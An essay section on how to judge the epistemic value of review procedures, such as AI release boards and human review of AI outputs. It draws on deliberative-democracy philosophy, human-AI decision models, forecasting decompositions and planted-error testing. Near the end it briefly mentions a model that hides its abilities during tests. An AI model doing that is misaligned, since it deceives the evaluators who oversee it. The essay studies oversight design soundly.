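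They can both be right, because they make different comparisons. The power to order tests adds nothing if we compare boards that have the same evidence on the day of the vote, but it adds five correct verdicts if we compare them from the day the developer applies for approval. A regulator deciding whether to give a board this power needs the second comparison, which also has to count the harm that rules do to the evidence. For example, if a regulator made developers penalise suspicious reasoning, its board could see less of that reasoning in transcripts but also know less about what the models do.

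## Can a procedure have epistemic value whatever it decides?

In the last example, we measured the value of the power to order tests by counting correct verdicts. The philosopher Fabienne Peter thinks such a count leaves out part of a procedure's epistemic value, because that value also depends on how people respond to one another's claims. She has argued for this in two quite different ways.

### Fair inquiry without a right answer

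Peter's earlier paper, *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, asks what makes a democratic decision legitimate. Estlund's answer depends partly on how often a procedure reaches the right decision. Peter wants an answer that doesn't rely on any independent standard of rightness, for two reasons.

Reasonable people want different things from politics. Peter borrows the economist Amartya Sen's idea that people have well-being but are also agents who choose their own goals. An official who calculated the best outcome for everyone would look after their well-being but ignore their agency. To respect people as agents, a society has to let them help judge what counts as a good outcome.

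The other reason is that people use discussion to work out what their problems are, as well as to choose an option. Peter thinks that when people still disagree after a vote, their objections can reveal something the majority has not understood. If we think of the vote as a test with a right answer, we will tend to see these people as mistaken. Anderson's account of learning from mistakes also allows for such objections to be informative, but Peter criticises the Deweyan approach behind it for assuming that people share the goals by which they would recognise a solution.

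To tell good discussion from bad, Peter adopts four conditions that the philosopher Helen Longino proposed for scientific communities:

- There are recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
- People who defend a claim and people who criticise it respond to each other.
- Critics can appeal to public standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
- Wealth and rank do not determine whose views people take seriously.

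The conditions especially target assumptions so widely shared that nobody states them. If all the engineers on a release board assume that attackers will write in English, it may take an outsider to point this out. In Peter's view, a decision is legitimate, whatever its content, if it results from a discussion that meets conditions like these and treats people as political equals.

In the doctoral thesis *Epistemic Democracy*, Cerovac (2015) objects, following the philosopher Cheryl Misak, that Peter needs a reason for choosing these four conditions. Responding to critics seems like a good rule because people who do it learn things and correct their mistakes. If Peter can't appeal to that, her list may only reflect our current ideas about good discussion. Peter allows people to revise the conditions, but Cerovac replies that a revision can only be an improvement relative to some aim. A mechanic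 asked to improve a car needs to know whether the owner wants it to be faster, safer or cheaper to run. Similarly, a board considering a new rule for its discussions needs to know what the discussions are for.

### Should a lucky coin decide?

Peter also raises three objections to Estlund's approach. Cerovac defends Estlund against them in *Epistemic Value of Public Deliberation in a Democratic Decision-Making Process*. The thesis gives the replies in more detail.

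Peter doubts that Estlund's approach can work in practice. If people can't agree on which decisions are correct, they can hardly agree on which procedure tends to reach them. Cerovac answers that people often agree in the end, though it may take decades to see whether a policy improved health or education. They need this agreement to judge the procedure's record, but not to accept each decision when it is made. Cerovac's reply works fairly well for a release board, at least for the models it approves, because people can often agree on whether a model has caused serious harm.

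She also thinks the independent standard is unnecessary, because a truly fair discussion would expose racist or sexist proposals anyway. Cerovac replies with Estlund's example of people who debate at length and then choose at random. They learn just as much from one another as they would if they voted, so if voting is still better, the natural explanation is that it is more likely than a random choice to produce the right decision. Peter could answer that people who choose at random ignore what the critics said. But people should take criticism into account either because this makes their decision more likely to be correct, which brings back the independent standard, or because ignoring the critics would be disrespectful, which is a moral reason.

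Her last objection is that Estlund treats discussion only as a way to select answers. Suppose a "semiperfect" coin were right more often than any democratic discussion. It would also be fair, since everyone would have equal influence on it (none). Estlund's approach seems to imply that the coin should decide. Cerovac admits that the approach misses something, but thinks that when a law affects people's deepest commitments, they care more about a good chance of the right answer than about what they learn along the way. An AI system that is usually right but never gives reasons would be much like this coin.

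### When equals disagree

Peter later changed her mind about accuracy. In *The Procedural Epistemic Value of Deliberation* (2012), she accepts that only accuracy has epistemic value in itself, but still argues that a discussion can have value beyond the accuracy of the beliefs it produces.

The argument concerns epistemic peers, people who take each other to be equally likely to make a mistake. Suppose two reviewers, Maya and Tom, are peers and have read the same safety report. Maya is 80% confident that the model is safe, and Tom is 20% confident. They explain their reasoning, and neither can find a mistake in the other's. Peter's argument then runs roughly as follows:

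1. The report supports only one level of confidence, so at least one of them has misjudged it.
2. Neither has independent evidence that the other did worse this time, for example by rushing. The disagreement itself is not such evidence.
3. Each therefore has a reason to move towards the other's view, even if one of them was right all along.
4. This reason comes from the other person's claim and not from anything in the report.
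5. Maya and Tom are therefore accountable to each other as well as to the truth.
6. A discussion in which they respect this has epistemic value beyond the accuracy of the beliefs it produces.

Peter doesn't need the first premise. Some philosophers who don't rely on it still count a peer's disagreement as evidence, just as a calculator's answer is evidence against a sum done in one's head. The third premise is essential. According to the "steadfast" view, Maya may keep her opinion if she responded well to the report, and Peter accepts that if this view is right, her argument fails from the start.

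The fourth premise adapts an idea from the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall. If someone is standing on your foot, your demand that they move gives them a reason to do so, simply because you have the authority to make it. Darwall thinks reasons for belief are different, because they depend on the truth. Peter thinks disagreement between peers falls between these two cases.

Cerovac objects that Maya and Tom are just two witnesses giving each other testimony. Tom's opinion matters to Maya only because she thinks he is as likely to be right as she is, so his authority still depends on how likely he is to find the truth.

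A short calculation supports Cerovac. We can measure a reviewer's error as the squared distance between their confidence and the truth. If the model is safe, Maya's error is 0.2² = 0.04 and Tom's is 0.8² = 0.64, an average of 0.34. If they both move to 50%, each has an error of 0.5² = 0.25. If the model is dangerous, Maya's and Tom's original errors swap, but the averages stay the same. Maya thinks she is as likely as Tom to be the one who is badly wrong, so moving reduces her expected error from 0.34 to 0.25.

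Maya therefore has a reason to move even if she cares only about accuracy. Peter is right that she should move even if doing so takes her further from the truth, but the same is true of anyone who follows good evidence that turns out to be misleading.

Cerovac also points out that peers could respect each other's opinions equally by voting without any discussion. If they should talk first, it is because talking tends to improve their decisions. It is also doubtful that citizens are peers. Two friends may well be peers when they disagree about what they had for lunch last week, but they may differ greatly in how much they know about healthcare systems.

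Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, limits the argument in a way that answers this last objection. If a town's engineer can determine whether a planned bridge is stable, there is no epistemic case for voting on the question. But suppose the experts on a committee considering a minimum wage have studied the same data and still disagree about whether the policy will increase unemployment. Nobody has the authority to settle the question, so their best option is to take one another's claims seriously. Peter adds that they may not need to be exact peers, as long as each gives the others some credibility.

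In such cases, Peter describes good discussion as a proxy for good epistemic conduct, which nobody can assess by checking the answer. This is her most plausible claim, and it is useful for review boards, which often have to decide before anyone can know who is right. But a proxy is valuable because of what it stands for. If discussions that met Peter's conditions usually led people away from the truth, we would stop using them as a proxy.

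### The value of being heard

Min (2020), in *Two Concepts of the Epistemic Value of Public Deliberation*, tries to combine the strengths of Estlund's and Peter's views. In the strong sense, which is Estlund's, epistemic value is a tendency to reach correct decisions. In the weak sense, the value of discussion lies in the exchange of reasons itself. Min suggests using the weak sense to judge a law when it is passed and the strong sense to judge it later by its consequences. Prohibition in the United States, for example, was legitimate when it became law, but lost support as its harmful effects became known and ended in 1933. Similarly, we could judge a release board at first by how it dealt with objections, and a year later by what the models it approved had done.

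This is a sensible timetable, but it doesn't show that exchanging reasons has a separate kind of epistemic value. Some of the benefits Min describes, such as learning what it is like to live on the minimum wage, are clearly epistemic, but they are a matter of knowing more about the world. Others, such as mutual respect, seem moral.

In one of Min's examples, a woman came to a Chicago traffic court with photographs showing that a sign forbidding a turn was hard to see. The judge dismissed her case without a hearing, as judges there often did, because they thought losing a day's pay was punishment enough. She had won, but she left angry. Min concludes that she cared more about how the judge treated her than about the result. That sounds like a complaint about respect. There was also an epistemic loss, because the court never learned about the sign and might fine other drivers unfairly, but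 this is a loss of accuracy in later cases.

Biale and Liveriero (2017), in *A multidimensional account of democratic legitimacy*, also hold that the epistemic value of deliberation comes from giving reasons and not from the quality of its outcomes. They recommend their account partly because it respects every citizen's agency. This consideration is important, but it again seems to be moral rather than epistemic.

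### Two boards with the same verdicts

We can test whether a procedure has epistemic value apart from its verdicts by comparing two procedures that reach the same verdicts. Suppose an AI system recommends releasing or blocking each of 100 models, and two boards review its recommendations. The hearing board invites objections, has the developer answer them and then votes. The rubber-stamp board signs whatever the system recommends. The hearing board happens to agree with every recommendation, so both boards make the same 100 decisions, 85 of them correct. Does the hearing board have anything of epistemic value that the rubber-stamp board lacks?

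The hearing board records why each model seemed safe or dangerous. If a model causes harm a year later, investigators can see which assumption failed, and the board can look for the same assumption in its other decisions. These benefits are delayed gains in accuracy. Its members also understand the models better. Understanding may be valuable in itself, but it consists at least partly of true beliefs about how a model works and what could go wrong. A broader measure of accuracy would include these beliefs, which a count of correct verdicts omits.

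**Justified confidence.** Suppose the hearing board answers every objection in 60 cases and is right in 57 of them, or 95%. In the other 40, at least one objection remains unanswered, and the board is right in 28, or 70%. The rubber-stamp board knows at most that the system is right 85% of the time, so it has to be equally confident about all 100. Both boards reach the same verdicts, but the hearing board can estimate more accurately how likely each verdict is to be correct. A regulator could use those estimates to monitor the doubtful models more closely.

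**The ability to correct itself.** Suppose no reader of the safety reports could have spotted the system's 15 mistakes. The next year, an update causes 15 more mistakes in every 100 recommendations, and these new ones are obvious to anyone who looks. If objections expose 12 of them and don't overturn any correct recommendations, the hearing board will judge 82 of 100 models correctly and the rubber-stamp board 70. The hearing board's ability to catch such mistakes made no difference to its verdicts in the first year, so the value of that ability lies entirely in making the board more accurate when conditions change.

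All three advantages depend on something outside the original 100 verdicts. To remove them, suppose that the two boards would agree in every situation, however bad the recommendation. Suppose also that nobody will ever read the hearing board's files, learn from its discussions or act on its levels of confidence. The hearing board has still listened to people and answered them, which the rubber-stamp board has not.

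A defender of Peter could say that the hearing board's members are also more responsible thinkers, and that this is an epistemic merit. We think better of a student who works out an answer than of one who copies it. But we also expect that student to do better on the next problem, and in this version of the example the hearing board never does better. Its remaining value is mostly the moral value of having treated people with respect.

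The test is therefore evidence against the idea that a procedure can have epistemic value wholly separate from accuracy. It also shows that simply counting verdicts can badly underestimate a procedure's value. Anyone comparing the two boards after the first year would have found no difference, and might have chosen the rubber stamp because it was cheaper.

### When greater accuracy is unfair

Peter thinks a procedure can have epistemic value beyond its accuracy. *An egalitarian challenge to increasing epistemic value in democracy* (Müller and Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) questions whether more accuracy always makes a procedure better overall.

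They imagine a court that hears 100 civil cases, each between a rich party and a poor one. Each group deserves to win 50 cases, but the court gets only 80% of cases right. Its errors fall equally on both groups, so each wins 40 of the cases it deserves to win and 10 that it doesn't. Then the rich hire an excellent law firm, which prevents all 10 of their undeserved losses.

| | Correct verdicts out of 100 | Deserved wins for the rich (out of 50) | Deserved wins for the poor (out of 50) |
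|---|---|---|---|
| Before the firm is hired | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| The firm prevents undeserved losses | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| The firm also wins one case it should lose | 89 | 50 | 39 |

The court's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the rich now win 60 cases and the poor 40. Müller and Ebrahimi Afrouzi argue that the poor have a complaint even though they have lost only cases they did not deserve to win. The rich now win every case they deserve to win, while the poor still win only four-fifths of theirs. The poor can object to this without claiming a right to benefit from mistakes.

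Going back to the old court could be called "levelling down", since it would harm the rich without winning the poor any more of the cases they deserve. That objection no longer applies if the firm also wins one case it should have lost. The court is then right 89% of the time, still much better than before, but the poor win only 39 of the 50 cases they deserve to win, so going back would win them one more.

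Human review of an AI system could have a similar effect. Suppose a social media platform's system wrongly removes 50 posts in English and 50 in Spanish, and all its reviewers read only English. If they restore 40 of the English posts, the platform has corrected 40 mistakes, but 50 of the 60 that remain affect Spanish speakers. An audit that reported only the total number of mistakes would not show this imbalance.

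Müller and Ebrahimi Afrouzi think reasonable people can disagree about whether to put accuracy first and use fairness only to break ties, or the reverse, and they do not conclude that the less accurate court is better. But even those who put accuracy first should prefer the more even distribution of errors when two procedures are equally accurate. This is a convincing reason to report a board's errors separately for each group they affect. The objection to the court is about fairness, so it isn't a reason to doubt that accuracy has epistemic value.

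### Boards are not electorates

The argument of *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* depends heavily on citizens' standing as equals. Citizens have a claim to take part because they must live under the decision and may have different goals. *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy* likewise treats members' acknowledgment of one another as equals as a main feature of deliberative democracy. Nine specialists appointed by a company have no such claim to decide on behalf of the public, however fairly they treat one another. A release board also usually has an agreed question, so it has less reason to give up an independent standard. Longino's conditions can still be useful working rules for the board, because she designed them for scientists rather than voters.

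The argument about peers applies more directly to boards, and Peter mentions committee work. It requires reviewers to regard each other as about equally reliable on the question before them, but not to be political equals. A doctor and a security engineer on the same board may be peers on whether the overall risk is acceptable but not on whether a piece of code is secure, where the doctor has good reason to defer to the engineer. The weaker version, which requires only that each person have some credibility, would cover more of their disagreements.

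The value of being heard depends on the standing of the people affected by a decision. It therefore matters more for a body that hears appeals than for one that reviews test results. If a platform removes someone's post, that person has a claim to an explanation and a chance to reply, even if the removal was correct. A developer may have a similar claim before a board that decides whether to release its model, but the people the model might harm usually do not take part.

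## How can the procedure's contribution be measured apart from the inputs?

If a procedure's epistemic value comes down to accuracy, as the comparison of the hearing board and the rubber-stamp board suggests, an experimenter should be able to measure it by changing only the procedure. She could collect safety reports on several hundred past models whose effects are now known, and randomly assign each report to either one reviewer or a panel of nine equally able ones. The panel's contribution is the difference in accuracy between the two. To measure the evidence's contribution, she would keep the procedure the same and give some reviewers fuller reports.

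### Dividing the credit

To study both changes together, she needs four groups. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of interpreting a report in the best possible way, as in the earlier example of a panel that shares its evidence. Ordinary reports are sound (not misleading) 85% of the time, and fuller ones 95%.

| | One reviewer is right | Panel of nine is right | Gain from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
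| Evidence sound 85% of the time | 64% | 78% | 14 points |
| Evidence sound 95% of the time | 68% | 86% | 18 points |
| Gain from better evidence | 4 points | 8 points | |

Together, the panel and the fuller reports raise accuracy by 22 points, from 64% to 86%. If the regulator introduces the panel first, the panel seems to add 14 points and the reports 8. If the reports come first, they seem to add 4 and the panel 18. Each change seems to add four more points when it comes second, and those four points exist only because the regulator made both changes.

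The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint gain in game theory, averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could be made. The panel gets the average of 14 and 18, or about 16 points, and the evidence gets the average of 4 and 8, or about 6. These shares add up to the total of 22 and don't depend on which change came first.

The split is a convention, and it holds only for these reviewers. If each interpreted reports well 90% of the time instead of 70%, the same calculation would credit about 8 points to the panel and about 9 to the evidence. A regulator rarely needs the split. If developers already supply the fuller reports, adding a panel of the 70% reviewers gains 18 points, and the regulator doesn't need to know how much it would have gained with worse reports.

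The experiment needs about 160 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 64% and 78% at the usual level of statistical significance. It needs about 3,600 in each to detect that the panel's gain is four points larger with better evidence. Few boards will ever review that many models, so most experiments can show that a procedure helps but not how much its benefit depends on the inputs.

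### The value of information and the behavioural penalty

Comparing the four groups shows how much better a panel does than one reviewer, but not how much room for improvement remains. To measure that, we need to know the best anyone could have done with the same information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses a perfectly rational decision-maker as this benchmark, similar to the perfect interpreter of a safety report in the earlier example.

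Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, apply the idea to a person who receives advice from an AI system. They define the value of a piece of information *S*, written *v*(*S*), as the greatest reduction in expected loss that it allows. "Loss" is whatever measure of error suits the task. If *H* is what the person knows and *A* is the AI's advice, the advice is worth

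*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*),

which is the value of having both minus the value of what the person already knew.

The value that advice adds to an expert's own judgment can be much smaller or much larger than the value of the advice alone. An AI system that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be very accurate and still add nothing to what the expert already knows. In an example from Amin and colleagues, where combining opinions adds much more, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. If one of them flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient independently, the chance is 83.1%. If a doctor should treat only patients who are more likely than not to be ill, neither flag alone ever changes a decision, so all of the value comes from combining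 them.

People don't always make the best use of what they have. Amin and colleagues show that

realised benefit = *v*(*A* | *H*) − behavioural penalty,

where the penalty is the decision quality lost because the person combines the information badly. If the penalty is larger than the value of the advice, the advice makes decisions worse.

In the earlier example of DocBot, the imaginary diagnostic tool, doctors were right about 80 patients out of 100 on their own and 86 when they reviewed DocBot's diagnoses. Suppose the best possible use of the doctors' own judgments and DocBot's diagnoses would get 94 right. DocBot's information could then add up to 14 correct diagnoses, but the doctors gain only 6 and miss the other 8 because they use it badly.

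The equation assumes that the doctors made the best use of their own knowledge before DocBot arrived. If they could have been right about 83 patients but managed only 80, DocBot's information is worth 11, and the gain of 6 is 11 − 8 + 3. The 3 is the number of patients they got wrong before DocBot by not making the best use of what they knew. Any errors of this kind that they make with DocBot are already included in the 8. A study that compares doctors with and without AI can't show whether the assumption holds unless it also estimates how well the doctors could have done alone.

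One common cause of the penalty is *correlation neglect*, or treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose half of all models are safe, and a safety report raises the probability that a particular model is safe to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. An AI adviser that has read only this report also estimates 80%. The reviewer has learned nothing new and should stay at 80%. If she treats the advice as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds to get 16 to 1 and becomes 94% confident. Out of 100 such models, she will expect 6 to be dangerous when 20 are. Her average squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.18, and the whole increase is a behavioural penalty, because the advice could not have improved her accuracy.

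Amin and colleagues work out when advice harms someone who makes this mistake. In their model, the person and the AI each draw on a common pool of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the overlap is less than half, the advice always helps. Suppose instead that the overlap is two thirds, and that the person's own information and what everyone knows beforehand each have a precision of 1 (higher precision means less error). By the paper's formulas, advice with a precision below 0.67 then makes the person's judgement less accurate, and if its precision is above 1.11, the AI would do better without the person. Their combined judgement is the best option only when the advice has a precision between 0.67 and 1.11.

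These thresholds are predictions from a simplified model, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real professions to later work. People also make other mistakes with advice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) treats how much a worker trusts the AI as a separate factor, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports evidence of "automation neglect", in which people give AI predictions too little weight.

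### From taking advice to checking an AI

In the model, a person makes the decision and the AI advises. In oversight, the AI usually proposes a decision and the person checks it. The same calculation works with the roles swapped, but we now measure *v*(*H* | *A*), the value of the person's knowledge to someone who already has the AI's output. DocBot alone was right about 90 patients, so the doctors' knowledge could add at most 4 correct diagnoses. But the doctors lose 8 by combining their knowledge badly with DocBot's output, so their review results in 4 fewer correct diagnoses than DocBot alone. The penalty is still 8 because swapping the roles changes only the baseline.

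The model carries over less well in another respect, because it treats what the person knows as fixed. A doctor who sees a confident diagnosis first may not examine the patient closely, so the AI's output can reduce *H* as well as affect how the doctor uses *H*. An experimenter could test this by recording what doctors look at before and after they see DocBot's answer.

The equation also implies that a procedure can improve decisions either by reducing the penalty or by raising the best possible result. When doctors had to write down their own diagnosis first and justify any change to DocBot's, the reviewed diagnoses were right for 91 patients instead of 86. If the doctors had the same information as before, the best possible result was still 94, so the rule cut the penalty from 8 to 3. A rule that let doctors order another scan might instead raise the best possible result above 94, though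 it could also increase the penalty if doctors found the scans hard to interpret.

### How much information do decisions contain?

The figure of 94 was invented. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, estimate such benchmarks from real data. They reason that if people have used a fact, it will show up in their decisions, so that someone who already knows the decisions gains little by learning the fact too. They call the possible gain the *agent-complementary information value*. For some information *V* and a set of decisions *D*, it is

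*R*(*D*, *V*) − *R*(*D*),

where *R* is the best average score anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. To estimate it, an analyst trains one algorithm to predict outcomes from the decisions alone and another to predict them from the decisions plus *V*, then compares how well each would do.

Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The participants gave their confidence as a percentage, then saw an AI model's prediction and could revise their answer. On the scale below, 0% is the best guess without any information, and 100% is the best use of everything recorded about the videos and the judgements.

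| Whose decisions | Share of the attainable information value |
|---|---|
| People alone | about 15% |
| AI alone | about 65% |
| People who had seen the AI's prediction | about 30% |

People who copied the AI's prediction would have kept its full 65%. Seeing the prediction doubled the information in people's actual decisions, but they still lost more than half of the information it offered. This loss is the behavioural penalty in real data. The percentages here measure information rather than the rate of correct answers. The AI's accuracy was also about 65%, but that is a separate figure.

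The method can also suggest a remedy. People had made less use than the AI of one helpful clue, a flickering face, so a procedure that told reviewers to look for flickering might help. The AI had made less use than people of whether the video showed a person with dark skin. Both findings depend on seven features that researchers had labelled by hand, and the 100% leaves out any other clue unless it was reflected in somebody's decision.

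Information value measures what a reader could learn from decisions, so it can be high even when the decisions are wrong. A reviewer who labelled every fake video genuine and every genuine video fake would score 100%, because anyone who knew this could reverse the answers. An evaluation therefore needs the error rate as well.

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices before and after seeing a prediction from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one also used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. Its predictions therefore contained more information that people didn't already have. The table shows how much each model's advice reduced people's average error, in percentage points.

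| What people saw | Model with more new information | Model with less |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| A standard explanation as well | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| The standard explanation, with highlights where the model had new information | 6.94 | 5.31 |

Averaged over all three conditions, the model with more new information did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Its advantage appeared only when highlights showed people where its information was new. Better information helped little until it was presented differently, much as the fuller reports helped one reviewer less than they helped a panel. But the highlights are also a kind of information, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate a change in procedure.

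### Bias, information and noise

A procedure can improve accuracy by removing a systematic mistake, making judgements less erratic or using more evidence. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, separate these possibilities with a statistical model called BIN. In their example, a person forecasts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25%.

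- **Information:** a forecaster who learns the result of the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The forecasts vary, but they vary with the truth.
- **Bias:** a forecaster who believes that the coin lands on heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is too high on average.
- **Noise:** a forecaster who is told about an unrelated toss, and thinks it is the first of the two, also says 50% or 0%. These forecasts vary just as much, but the variation has nothing to do with the truth.

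A single forecast of 50% could come from bias, information, noise or a mixture of them, but their effects differ over many questions. Bias shifts the average forecast away from how often the events happen, information makes forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes, and noise is the remaining variation.

The data came from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of people forecast political and economic events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of the year. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial on probability and some to teams that could debate their predictions. Comparing the randomly assigned groups shows that these treatments improved accuracy, and the BIN model estimates how they did so. The percentages below are reductions in the Brier score (the average squared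 error of a probability forecast) for forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known.

| Treatment | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who worked alone | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Training people in teams | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

The tutorial was meant to correct biases such as ignoring how often similar events happen, but it worked almost entirely by making forecasts less erratic. Teams also reduced this noise, as well as reducing bias and using more information. Of these three improvements, using more information contributed the least, even though pooling what members know is a main argument for discussion. This may be partly because the forecasters could all read the same news, whereas a board whose members have private knowledge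 has more to pool.

Bias, information and noise affect one another, so Satopää and colleagues face the same problem as in the example of the four groups, and they also solve it with the Shapley value. For example, if a forecaster's answers are so noisy that they are effectively random, perfect information achieves nothing until the noise is removed. The credit each improvement gets therefore depends on the order in which we imagine making them.

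These estimates are fairly rough. The actual scores of trained forecasters improved by about a quarter in teams, more than the 18% in the table. The model also counts any variation unrelated to the outcome as noise, which could include systematic effects that it leaves out. Satopää and colleagues tested the model on simulated data and in a small experiment in which they deliberately added bias, noise or information, and it detected which one they had changed.

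BIN's three parts also do not correspond to inputs and procedure. "Information" means what forecasters use, so it can rise because someone supplies new evidence (an input) or because a colleague mentions an article that everyone else has missed (the procedure). Which of these happened can be determined only from the design of the experiment.

### Changing only the way judgements are combined

Inputs are easiest to keep the same when a procedure only combines judgements that people have already made, because an analyst can recalculate the group's answer from one set of old forecasts under different rules. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) did this with forecasts from the same tournament.

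Averaging the probabilities given by untrained people who worked alone improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 because the average was more biased and less informed than a typical forecast. Averages tend to be too close to 50%. Averaging also dilutes what one person knows and the others don't, because it treats every disagreement as an error. A more complicated rule, which estimates how much of the disagreement reflects different knowledge, reduced noise and bias and increased information. The rule worked less well for people in teams, who had already shared much of what they knew. The best way to combine judgements therefore depends on how the group produced them.

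A release board could copy this method with little effort. If each of its nine members records a probability of serious harm before each vote, an analyst can later calculate what the verdicts would have been under majority voting, averaging or a rule that lets any two members block a release. The analyst can't tell what would have happened without discussion unless the members also recorded their views before it began.

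AI reviewers make it easier to change one thing at a time, because researchers can start each version from an identical copy. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on the same questions with five different rules for rewarding its forecasts. On 965 new questions, two versions had almost the same Brier scores, 0.1648 and 0.1653, compared with 0.1861 for the untrained model. The BIN analysis suggested that versions with similar scores had different mixtures of bias, information and noise. However, some versions wrote about seven times as much as others during training, so the experiment did not hold everything else constant. The main comparison also used only one training run for each rule.

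### What the methods need

| Method | What it separates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Four-group experiment | Gains from the procedure and from the evidence | Random assignment and hundreds of cases with known answers |
| Value of information | What the information allows and what people lose by misusing it | Recorded decisions, known outcomes and an agreed measure of loss |
| BIN | Bias, information and noise | Probability forecasts on many questions with known outcomes |
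| Planted errors | Errors that reviewers catch and miss | Realistic errors that reviewers can't recognise as tests |
| Same cases given to several panels | Disagreement due to noise | Repeated reviews, but no known outcomes |

Judging reviewers by how they behave, rather than against known outcomes, can be badly misleading. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) analysed 541,621 decisions by bookkeepers who checked an AI system's classification of financial transactions. They scored reviewers higher for working quickly, being consistent and rarely changing their minds. Among the reviewers who rarely revised their own decisions, one group's corrections survived 99.2% of the time and another's only 5.2%, yet the second group had the higher score (76.2 against 70.1).

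A correction "survived" if no other reviewer overturned it. Sinha and Pandey acknowledge that survival is only a proxy for being right. Survival also depends on the procedure under study, since a correction that nobody reviews again will always survive. If all the bookkeepers shared a mistaken belief about tax, their wrong corrections would survive too.

Even good outcome data may not show what each reviewer contributes. Sinha and Pandey calculated Shapley values for individual reviewers by estimating how much worse the AI system would be without each one's corrections. The values were related to how many corrections people made but not to any measure of their quality. The system learned from the majority view, and removing one good reviewer rarely changed that view when others agreed. A board that votes has the same problem, so an experiment can show that nine reviewers are better than one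 without giving a reliable way to rank the nine.

An experimenter who plants an error knows the right answer in advance. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends regular tests of this kind for people who review AI systems' work on software, both with and without the machine's help. Reviewers who never override a machine known to make errors are not really reviewing it, so the paper also recommends comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often it is wrong.

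The test must include correct outputs as well, because reviewers can spoil them. Reviewers who fix 80% of planted errors but spoil 2% of correct outputs would raise accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time, and lower it if the AI is right 99% of the time. Reporting only the 80% would make them look equally useful in both cases.

The 80% catch rate also may not hold in ordinary work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that human review is not "a fixed safety multiplier", because how much people catch depends on how common errors are, how heavy the workload is and what information accompanies the output. Reviewers get far more practice at finding errors when 12 cases in 40 are wrong than when 1 in 1,000 is. Testers can also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

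It takes more than one verdict to tell whether a procedure is noisy. If a board says that a model is 95% likely to be safe and the model then causes serious harm, the board may have been biased, erratic or poorly informed, or it may have been right about the odds and unlucky. Satopää and colleagues used between 87 and 191 questions in each of their comparisons.

Giving the same reports to two separate panels can show the minimum for their average error rate, even if nobody ever learns the right answers. Whenever one panel votes to release a model and the other votes to block it, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of reports, their average error rate is at least 10%. It could be much higher, because this method cannot detect mistakes that both panels make, such as trusting the same misleading test.

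### Rare disasters

Known outcomes are hardest to obtain for the events that release boards most want to prevent. Suppose 1 in 1,000 models approved under one procedure causes a disaster, and a better procedure would halve that rate. An experimenter would need about 47,000 releases under each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A clean record is also weak evidence, because a board whose approvals led to disaster 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of approving 100 models without one.

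Evaluators can use more common events instead, such as minor incidents, near misses and planted faults. This gives them enough cases, but assumes a procedure that catches ordinary problems will also catch extraordinary ones. A board may become very good at spotting models that give bad medical advice without getting any better at spotting one that hides its abilities during tests. Better performance on common problems is some evidence of a good procedure, but it can't show how many disasters the procedure prevents.

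The methods that compare actual decisions with the best possible ones have a similar weakness. They use an algorithm that has to learn from past cases which evidence predicts a disaster. If none of those cases ended in disaster, the algorithm can't learn this, and may estimate that a crucial warning sign has no predictive value.

### Contested values

Every method that scores decisions needs someone to say how bad each kind of error is. Suppose two procedures judge the same models. Procedure A releases 2 dangerous ones and blocks 20 safe ones, while procedure B releases 5 dangerous ones and blocks 5 safe ones. If all errors count equally, B is better, with 10 errors against 22. If releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as blocking a safe one, A is better, with a weighted total of 40 against 55. The two tie when releasing a dangerous model is five times as bad, so the ranking depends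 on whether the right weight is above or below five, which more data cannot show.

Disagreement about how bad each kind of error is sometimes makes no difference to the comparison. Guo and colleagues compared five AI models that looked for heart problems in chest X-rays, using blood tests as the standard of correctness. They repeated the comparison under a wide range of views about how bad a missed illness is relative to a false alarm. One model provided the most information under all of them, so doctors who weighed the two errors differently could still agree on which model to use. An evaluator of review boards could try the same check before asking anyone to settle on how much worse one error is than the other.

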